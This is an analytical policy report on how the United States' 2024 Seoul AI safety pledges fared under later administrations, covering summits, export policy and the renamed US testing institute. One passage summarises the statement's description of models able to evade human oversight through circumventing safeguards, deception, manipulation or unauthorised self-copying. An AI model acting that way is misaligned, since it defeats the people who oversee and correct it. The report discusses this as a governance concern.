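# The US endorsement of the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI safety, and what became of its pledges

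## What the United States endorsed in Seoul

Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the European Union endorsed the non-binding *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. The statement covers the risks of the most capable AI models, government support for AI industries, and the sharing of AI's benefits within and between countries. The Biden administration endorsed it for the United States. Donald Trump returned to the presidency eight months later, so for most of the time since the endorsement, the United States has had an administration that played no part in agreeing the statement.

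### From Bletchley to Seoul

The statement came out of the second in a series of international AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, focused on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Leaders from 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration there, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The participants also decided to hold further summits, first in South Korea and then in France. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describe this sequence in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

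South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024 and put "innovation" and "inclusivity" on the agenda alongside safety. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person on the second.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and the Ministerial Statement followed a day later with more endorsers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published both texts together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Declaration is short and general. It supports the creation of safety institutes and calls for more international cooperation, but it does not mention risk thresholds or testing by outsiders. In its annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders expressed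 a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of partners in AI safety science. The Ministerial Statement describes in much more detail what a dangerous model might be able to do.

### Who endorsed it and who attended

The United States endorsed the Ministerial Statement along with 26 other countries and the EU. Nine of those countries, like the United States, also backed the Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The other 17 were Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

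China took part in the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement. A same-day report by the regulatory news service MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), described China as present but not party to the agreements.

Eight governments endorsed the statement but appear on neither of two government lists of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' session, including China and the United States. The official list of summit participants, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has the same 19 and Italy. The eight may have endorsed from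 their capitals, or the lists may be incomplete. The UK government's summit programme, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), put the number of countries at the ministers' session at 30.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States on the first day, and an Associated Press caption in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024), a Bulgarian news agency's photo gallery, describes President Yoon Suk Yeol listening to her speech over the video link. The US representative on the second day is harder to identify. Both participant lists give only countries. Associated Press captions from the ministers' session, in another BTA gallery titled *South Korea AI Summit* (2024), identify British, South Korean, German and Saudi officials but no American. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *AISI 海外出張報告* (2024), a report on official travel, noted a separate meeting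 with the US side in Seoul but named no one. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), was in the city, because Allen recalled meeting her at the summit when he interviewed her for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), but none of these records shows whether she attended the ministers' session.

### The Commerce Department's part

The statement opens with "We, the Ministers of", followed by the countries, and names no department. The pledges are therefore those of the United States. Attributing them to the Commerce Department would be an inference, though a reasonable one for the paragraph on safety institutes, because AISI belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce.

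On 21 May, the day before the ministerial statement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for AISI, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The vision was built on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It gave the institute three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support coordination among the institutions working on AI safety. AISI was to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and risk mitigation, and carry out technical research.

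Raimondo also announced that the department and AISI "will help launch" a global scientific network of safety institutes and similar government offices. The network was to extend AISI's existing partnerships with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore and with the European AI Office, and AISI intended to bring the members together near San Francisco later in the year. (The network started that November, and both it and AISI have since changed their names.) The department tied this plan to the leaders' Statement of Intent, released the same day. The wording "will help launch" is firmer than anything on safety institutes in the Ministerial Statement.

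### The pledges, sorted by verb

Governments negotiate the verbs in such texts, and the verbs in this one follow a pattern. The table goes from the firmest wording to the loosest and uses the paragraph numbers of the AI Seoul Summit text: 1.1 to 1.6 on safety, 2.1 to 2.4 on innovation, 3.1 to 3.3 on inclusivity, and W1 to W4 on the way forward.

| Ministers' wording | Paragraphs | What they attached to it |
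|---|---|---|
| "are committed" | 2.3 (twice), 3.2, 3.3 | Access to AI resources for small firms, start-ups, universities and researchers; AI education; support for advances in AI |
| "resolve" | W2 | Work on future evidence-based reports about AI risk |
| "plan" | 1.6, W3 | Sharing best practices and evaluation datasets; testing guidelines; identifying severe-risk thresholds |
| "aim", "intend", "seek" | 1.6, 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | Interoperable safety work; AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance; inclusive development; linguistic diversity; a voice for developing countries |
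| "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm", "note" | Most paragraphs, including 1.2 to 1.5 | Governments' role in managing frontier risks and promoting external evaluation; the dangers themselves |
| "encourage", "welcome" | 1.1, 2.4 | Transparency by developers; energy-saving chips and data centres; retraining of workers |

The word "committed" does not appear in the safety paragraphs. Paragraph 1.1 calls it "imperative" to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks, but only encourages "relevant actors", chiefly the organisations that build and deploy AI, to assess and prevent harm. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognise their role in setting up frameworks for managing frontier risks and their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", which are tests of a model by someone other than its developer. A government could promote such tests by requiring them in law, offering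 them through a government laboratory, or giving a speech in their favour.

The role in external evaluation set out in paragraph 1.2 also extends to models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. For most of the 27 countries, that was a very small set in 2024. Two months after the summit, Kelly told CSIS that the United States was the clear leader in AI innovation and hosted the companies at the cutting edge, which means that the paragraph applied mainly to the United States.

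Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 contain the most specific language in the text. The ministers agreed that a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. A model could also pose a severe risk if it were able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers promised little in response to these risks. They "note the importance" of gathering more data on highly agentic systems, which can act with little supervision, and "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment. Paragraph 1.5 leaves the "particular responsibility" for safety with developers.

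The ministers set out actual plans in two places. In 1.6 they plan to work through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions" to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. In W3 they plan to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They also state an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the French summit.

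The statement uses firm verbs for vague goals. Ministers are committed to "supporting an environment conducive to AI-driven innovation" (2.3), to "promoting AI education" (3.2) and to "supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies" (3.3). Almost any government with a technology budget already does these things, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that one had failed. The safety plans use weaker verbs but are easier to check and easier to break, because a dataset, a testing guideline or a threshold either exists or doesn't.

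Within hours, public accounts had lost much of this distinction between stronger and weaker language. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the hosts' closing press release, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks". It also said countries had "committed to working with companies" on safeguards, although the ministers had only acknowledged the need to do so. The law firm Freshfields kept closer to the statement's wording, telling clients that the signatories had "set the ambition" to develop shared thresholds.

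### What the endorsement obliges a government to do

The United States took on no new legal obligations by endorsing the Ministerial Statement. A treaty continues to bind a state after an election, until the state withdraws or the treaty ends. For the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Ministerial Statement has none of a treaty's provisions for ratification, entry into force, supervision, penalties or withdrawal. The Washington Times reported at the time that the summit's agreements were not binding.

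The only binding law in the statement is law that already existed. Paragraph 1.3 affirms the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". The United States had its obligations under those instruments before Seoul, and they do not depend on the statement.

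A later administration can therefore drop the pledges without breaking any law or telling anyone. But it inherits a political commitment, because the endorsement was made in the name of the United States. The other 26 countries can fairly ask the new administration whether it still supports the pledges.

The statement is easy to criticize as empty. In most of its sentences, the governments recognize or encourage something. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "may include" soften the rest, and the statement sets aside no money and makes no named official responsible. Much of the diplomacy in Seoul also repeated earlier commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the governments behind the Declaration had "reaffirmed their prior commitments". Governments and technology companies sent less important representatives than they had to Bletchley, according to the Manila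 Bulletin's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI*. Even Allen and Adamson, who defend the meeting, see some merit in the complaint that the added topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive.

Their defence is that Seoul had substantive results, namely more safety institutes and a signed intention to link them. That is a good argument for the summit but a weaker one for the Ministerial Statement, because the leaders signed the intention and the plan for carrying it out came from Raimondo. The ministers made a narrower contribution by getting 27 governments to accept a description of severe risk that named specific capabilities. Those governments included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, none of which had joined the leaders' text. The Korea Economic Institute of America, a registered agent of a South Korean public body, credits the statement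 with extending the Declaration's commitments to risk areas such as chemical weapons.

Statements like this can also give officials political justification for technical work. Kelly, explaining the planned network to CSIS, pointed to the commitments that leaders and ministers had made at Bletchley and Seoul and said the next step was to "bring the nerds together" to compare research and agree on good testing practice. If such statements work this way, their effect depends on whether lower-level officials act on them, and a new administration can prevent that without mentioning Seoul. The critics are right about the law, but the text still includes a few actions that a government can visibly take or fail to take.

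### Kept, lapsed or repudiated

Because there is no legal standard to apply, the pledges have to be judged by what the US government did and what its officials said. A pledge counts as kept if the government did what the ministers described, such as sharing evaluation datasets with other institutes or helping to write a testing guideline. The government's motive and the programme's name don't matter, so the work still counts if it continued after officials had dropped the word "safety" or found a different reason for it.

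A pledge has lapsed if the work stopped or never started, or if a target date passed, while nobody in office rejected the aim. It has been repudiated only if someone with authority to speak for the United States rejected the aim itself, or if the government adopted a policy incompatible with it. Declining to sign a later summit's declaration does not by itself amount to repudiation, because that declaration may contain things the Seoul text did not. The reasons officials gave for declining are better evidence.

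These tests fit some paragraphs badly. Paragraph 1.2 recognizes a role but doesn't pledge any action, so it can only be tested by whether the government behaved as if it had that role. A kept pledge also proves little about Seoul's influence, since the United States would probably have paid for AI education and research computing without any summit. The threshold plan in W3 needs the least interpretation because the ministers specified an output and a deadline: proposals before the summit in France, which took place in February 2025.

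## Inclusive AI and shared governance: the US position after January 2025

The inclusivity pledges need more interpretation than the threshold plan. In paragraph 3.1 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers recognized that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably", including with vulnerable groups. In paragraph 3.2, on capacity-building (helping people and institutions learn to build and use AI), they committed to AI education to narrow the gaps between and within countries. They also saw a need for joint research and training with developing countries, so that these countries could design and develop AI as well as use it. And they wanted AI systems to reflect the world's linguistic and cultural diversity.

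Paragraph 3.3 refers to the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims on poverty, health, climate and other matters that UN members adopted in 2015. The ministers sought "inclusive governance approaches", with developing countries taking part in joint efforts and discussions to reach those goals. Inclusivity in the Seoul text therefore meant a share in the technology and a say in international decisions about it. The Trump administration has adopted a version of sharing the technology but resisted shared decision-making.

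In two neighbouring paragraphs, the ministers also encouraged developers to consider AI's environmental footprint (2.4) and looked forward to continuing their collaboration "to advance discussions on AI governance" (W4).

### The Paris declaration

The next summit was held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. Its declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence, took up much of the inclusivity agenda. The published text lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission (AI Action Summit, 2025). The United States and Britain declined to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, DW). Of the 27 countries that had endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 are on the Paris list. The six missing are the United States, Britain, Israel, the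 Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

The United States had already endorsed milder versions of much of what it refused in Paris:

| Subject | Seoul, endorsed by the US in May 2024 | Paris, refused by the US in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing benefits | Benefits "should be shared equitably" | Narrow inequalities and reduce digital divides |
| Developing countries | Capacity-building, joint research and training | Capacity-building, plus a new platform and incubator for public-interest AI |
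| Sustainable Development Goals | Joint efforts and discussions to speed up progress | Faster progress towards the goals as a way to bridge digital divides |
| Language | Linguistic diversity throughout an AI system's life | Linguistic diversity as one subject of a "global reflection" |
| Environment | Encourage developers to consider energy and resource use | Sustainable AI as a main priority; an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency |
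| Governance | Continue discussions | Start a UN Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel |
| Safety | Detailed description of severe risks | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul; a promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" |
| New in Paris | (none) | Market concentration, gender equality, consumer protection, observatories on AI and jobs |

The largest change is in the governance row. The Seoul ministers agreed to keep talking but named no forum, while the Paris signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start two specific UN bodies. A government that wanted to keep the UN out of AI policy therefore had a reason to refuse the Paris text that did not apply to the Seoul one. The promise on information integrity was probably also unwelcome to an administration that regarded much government action against misinformation as censorship.

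### Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech to the summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and protect the companies that already dominate the market. He said those companies often ask for safety rules, so governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. His examples of bad regulation were European: the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

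The argument about incumbents is partly right, since a large company can absorb a fixed compliance cost that might bankrupt a small one. It is a much weaker reason to refuse the Paris declaration, which imposed no rules and whose signatories listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. Vance warned in the same speech against AI "dominated by massive players". He never mentioned the declaration, so the administration's reasons for refusing it have to be inferred from his broader complaints.

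Vance also left more room for international cooperation than his best-known lines suggest. He said the world needed "international regulatory regimes" that fostered AI instead of strangling it. According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), an edited version of the speech, he conceded near the end that not all safety concerns disappear, though he wanted governments to focus on opportunity.

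Supporters welcomed the speech as a clean break. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, called the Biden approach "fundamentally fear-based" and noted that Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in his first week. French President Emmanuel Macron responded in his closing address, after Vance had left. Hallam reported that Macron also wanted less red tape but argued that people would reject AI as unreliable without regulation that gave them grounds to trust it.

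The refusal alone does not show that the United States had repudiated the Seoul pledges. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, also refused to sign the Paris text, saying that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wanted stronger safety measures, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Vance did not object to capacity-building or linguistic diversity. The United States did repudiate one element of paragraph 3.3 in March 2025, when a US representative told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, but this had nothing to do with AI.

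### New Delhi: a declaration the United States could sign

A year later, the United States did endorse a summit declaration. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the delegation to New Delhi, which included senior State and Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), dated 19 February, lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91.

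The New Delhi text overlaps with Seoul on access to AI resources, education, training and scientific collaboration. The endorsers also stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI, citing AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, which is close to Seoul's paragraph 2.4. But they promised very little. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the governments only "take note" of most of the summit's new initiatives. The text does not contain the words "governance", "safety", "risk" or "human rights" or refer to the Sustainable Development Goals, and governments could sign it without accepting a UN role in AI.

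At the same summit Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that bureaucracies and centralized control would hold back adoption. He had already taken this position in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary.

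The speech and the endorsement are compatible if "global governance" means binding rules or international bodies with authority over states. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants in the summit, says the endorsement may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding international rules and new governance bodies. The declaration's wording supports that reading, since its endorsers created no authority and twice affirmed respect for national sovereignty or national laws.

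Other parts of the speech are harder to reconcile with it. Kratsios warned countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts, a description that fits a declaration in which governments mostly take note of things. He also criticized the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue is a discussion forum that can't impose rules on the United States, so he was objecting to the subject and setting of the discussion, not only to binding law. The administration was hostile to this multilateral meeting on governing AI, though it was willing to join a very large one on spreading the technology.

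That distinction matters for W4. The ministers in Seoul had promised only to continue discussing AI governance. Almost any meeting would satisfy that pledge, so the US met it by attending in New Delhi. But the ministers had also affirmed the need for "collaborative international approaches" and for developing countries to take part in governance discussions. If governance must be local, as Kratsios said, then the administration had rejected that aim, and the shared-governance half of inclusivity counts as repudiated.

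### Exports as a form of inclusion

The administration has its own policy for the other half, a share in the technology. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. The Commerce Department evaluates proposals, and federal financing supports exports of American AI, according to a summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The "stack" is everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

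In New Delhi, Kratsios presented these exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty", which he defined as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country can realistically build the whole stack alone, and that a country that delays adoption while it tries will fall behind. He said countries should instead buy the best available components now, keep the infrastructure and sensitive data within their borders, and let their own companies develop alternatives. He said developing countries were already falling behind in adoption, and cited a lack of finance and technical skills, obstacles that rich countries face to a lesser degree.

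The measures Kratsios announced addressed both. Several federal agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, had started AI programmes to help developing countries pay for American systems, and a new World Bank fund had the same purpose. A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help public services use AI. A National Champions Initiative would integrate partner countries' AI companies into the American stack. Kratsios also promised that buyers could adapt American models to local languages and cultures.

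Much of this matches the Seoul wording on capacity-building and linguistic diversity, and it is more specific. The administration can also argue that its predecessor was less inclusive in practice. Kratsios pointed out that Trump had repealed the Biden-era "diffusion framework", a set of export controls that, according to Kratsios, had put partner countries such as India in a second tier. Subsidized loans and technical volunteers may also help a health ministry in a poor country more than a statement about equity would.

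The match is incomplete because the ministers wanted developing countries to gain abilities in the "design, development and utilization" of AI, while the export measures are mostly about utilization. Kratsios announced no joint research, and volunteers may install a system without training local people to build the next one. The programme is also meant to help American companies sell. Abel Torres of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the delegation's emphasis on deployment because it benefits US firms that dominate the market for applied AI.

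Brookings, drawing on a report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, agrees with Kratsios that full self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries, but it recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps what it depends on, diversifies its suppliers and uses common standards so that it can combine their products. A package of chips, cloud services and models from a single country fits poorly with that advice, even if the buyer owns the data centre. Vance had warned in Paris that cheap technology from authoritarian states could leave a country under a foreign master's control. Depending on American suppliers carries less of that danger, but a buyer still has to worry about future export controls, prices and updates. Brookings did credit Kratsios with adjusting his pitch to partners' wish for autonomy instead of offering everyone the same package.

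Kratsios was openly hostile to some of the Seoul vocabulary, describing "climate or equity" as ideological, risk-focused obsessions that become excuses for bureaucracy. He objected to using them as grounds for regulation, but evidently thought it was worth spending public money on the gap between rich and poor countries. The administration therefore dropped equity as a principle while pursuing wider access as a commercial and diplomatic aim. It kept less of the Seoul position on the environment. It endorsed the New Delhi sentence on energy efficiency, but neither Vance nor Kratsios used his speech to encourage developers to limit their footprint, and Vance said the world needed to build up its energy supply.

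The capacity-building pledge is the one most likely to have continued under another name, but announcements are weak evidence that it did. A better test will be how much lending reaches developing countries and what skills remain there afterwards.

### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would now refer to "super" instead of "artificial" intelligence, and a State Department official instructed diplomats to do the same. An executive order of 29 September requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", as far as the law permits, and not to acknowledge the old term in official settings. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that he did not like anything artificial.

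The order's stated reason for the new name is that it better conveys the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities". That fits the turn from safety to opportunity that Vance announced in Paris. The name is poor evidence of any change in what the government does, because renaming the technology doesn't fund export loans or cancel safety tests. It also doesn't mean that officials believe every AI system is superintelligent in the usual sense of far exceeding human ability. The practical effects are that anyone following US policy must now search for two terms, and that American negotiators may ask for wording in joint texts that other governments don't use.

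### The international meetings of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the administration was doing more about AI security at home, including through a June executive order, which Pompilio (2026) described in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* for the legal publication Lawfare. International talks were increasingly a contest between the United States and China. Brookings titled its briefing on that summer's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

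Britain sought a position between the camps. In September its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to act as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He warned the UN General Assembly about the dangers of unconstrained AI on the day he first met Trump. The meeting went well, and Trump called him "a natural business person", as Lawless (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham*. Burnham also announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States. But Trump rejected the global rules Burnham wanted, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*, and his administration still preferred to deal with one partner at a time.

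On 30 November, Burnham proposed a more definite plan, the Manchester Compact. It would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in the operation of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Trump had objected to global rules in general two months earlier, in September, so his objection cannot be treated as a response to the Compact. At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the United States would support it.

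The form of the Compact may matter as much as its content. The New Delhi endorsement suggests that the United States could accept a voluntary text that gave no role to a new international body. The Compact's content would depart little from the Seoul statement, in which the United States had already accepted the need for "meaningful human oversight" and a government role in promoting outside testing.

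## Cooperation between government AI institutes

In paragraph 1.6 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the governments planned to share, "as appropriate", best practices and evaluation datasets (sets of questions or tasks for measuring what a model can do), and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines. They also aimed for interoperability, so that institutes in different countries could compare and combine their work, and recognized that testing methods should take account of different languages and cultures.

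In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the ministers resolved to work together on future evidence-based reports about AI risk. Their model was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an independent review whose interim edition had just been published.

A government can easily use the phrase "as appropriate" as an excuse to share nothing, but there are also legitimate reasons to withhold some tests. A dataset that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is sensitive. If a test becomes public, it can also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers.

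### The launch in San Francisco

The Biden administration acted on the pledge within six months. On 20 and 21 November 2024, the Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US institute, AISI, became the Network's chair. All ten members had endorsed the Ministerial Statement, but 18 of the 27 countries that endorsed it were not in the Network.

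The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work in its mission statement: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members might run joint tests and share results from national ones, and they planned to share technical tools with countries at all levels of development.

The Network had already finished its first joint test, led by experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false statements about material given to the model. The most useful result was that small differences in method, and in the techniques for getting the model to perform at its best, could affect the scores. This is a practical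 problem for "interoperability" because institutes that get different scores from the same model cannot rely on each other's work.

Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. They announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material and impersonations. The US contribution was $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency. This was the largest contribution for a single year, but it was for AI projects in USAID's partner countries generally, of which research on synthetic content was only one part. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years. In 2025, the Trump administration dismantled USAID, which was supposed to pay the US contribution.

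At the same meeting, the Commerce Department announced a US-only taskforce in which AISI would test models for national security risks with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The next administration accepted this national security work more readily than the rest of what AISI did.

### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. This is an odd description of AISI, because its agreements with AI companies were voluntary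 and nobody had to follow its guidance.

Lutnick kept much of the institute's work. CAISI stayed inside NIST, his department's standards agency. CAISI was to write guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers, work with the defence and intelligence agencies, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The Seoul ministers had also singled out chemical and biological weapons in paragraph 1.3 of their statement.

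The task list no longer mentions synthetic content or models that evade human oversight. The ministers had described such models at length in paragraph 1.4, and the words "such as" in the list leave CAISI free to study them. In place of these subjects, Lutnick added the assessment of AI systems from adversary countries, including a search for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence.

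The institute's foreign role changed the most. One of AISI's three goals had been to support coordination among institutions working on AI safety. Lutnick instead told CAISI to protect American technology abroad from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to help secure US "dominance" of international AI standards. He did not mention the Network. Shared testing methods can still serve the goal of dominance, because testing would be interoperable if every country used American methods. But the United States now had less reason to work on methods that other countries had designed.

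Observers immediately disagreed about how much the new name meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's task list gives some support to MacKenzie's reading on testing for weapons and cyber risks, and to Carvao's on nearly everything international.

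### A small office without a permanent director

By October 2026 the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI. This renaming seems to have changed much less than Lutnick's did. CAISSI still belongs to the Commerce Department and still evaluates advanced models. NIST's list of recent news shows that, under the new name, it has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Testers need to know this to judge the weapons risks in paragraph 1.3.

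The US institute's small budget is a bigger problem than its name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, so a smaller workload doesn't easily explain the gap.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the institute, and then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that Burns was replaced because the White House had realized he used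 to work for Anthropic, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, repeated this explanation.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

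Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the institute. Around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, a technology news site. In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who said the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

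A White House official defended the October plan by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the institute might gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that the White House might politicize technical decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or soften findings that the technology industry disliked. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

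The practical argument is somewhat persuasive. The rest of the government can easily ignore an office with an acting director and $10 million, and test results are useless if they never reach the people deciding what to do about a model. But the officials could brief the White House without reporting to it. The arrangement also makes American results harder for foreign institutes to use, because those institutes must trust that nobody has altered the results for political reasons. No public evidence shows that anyone has, but the American institute has not published some of its test results, which makes this harder to check.

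### The Network without "safety"

The Network outlasted the institute that first chaired it. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the dropped word in its headline. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still listed all ten founding members, including the United States, and presented the renaming as a "re-focus" on the science of testing.

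The United States alone does not explain why the Network dropped "safety" from its name. Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and all ten members could still agree on measurement. The new name also accurately describes the Network's later work.

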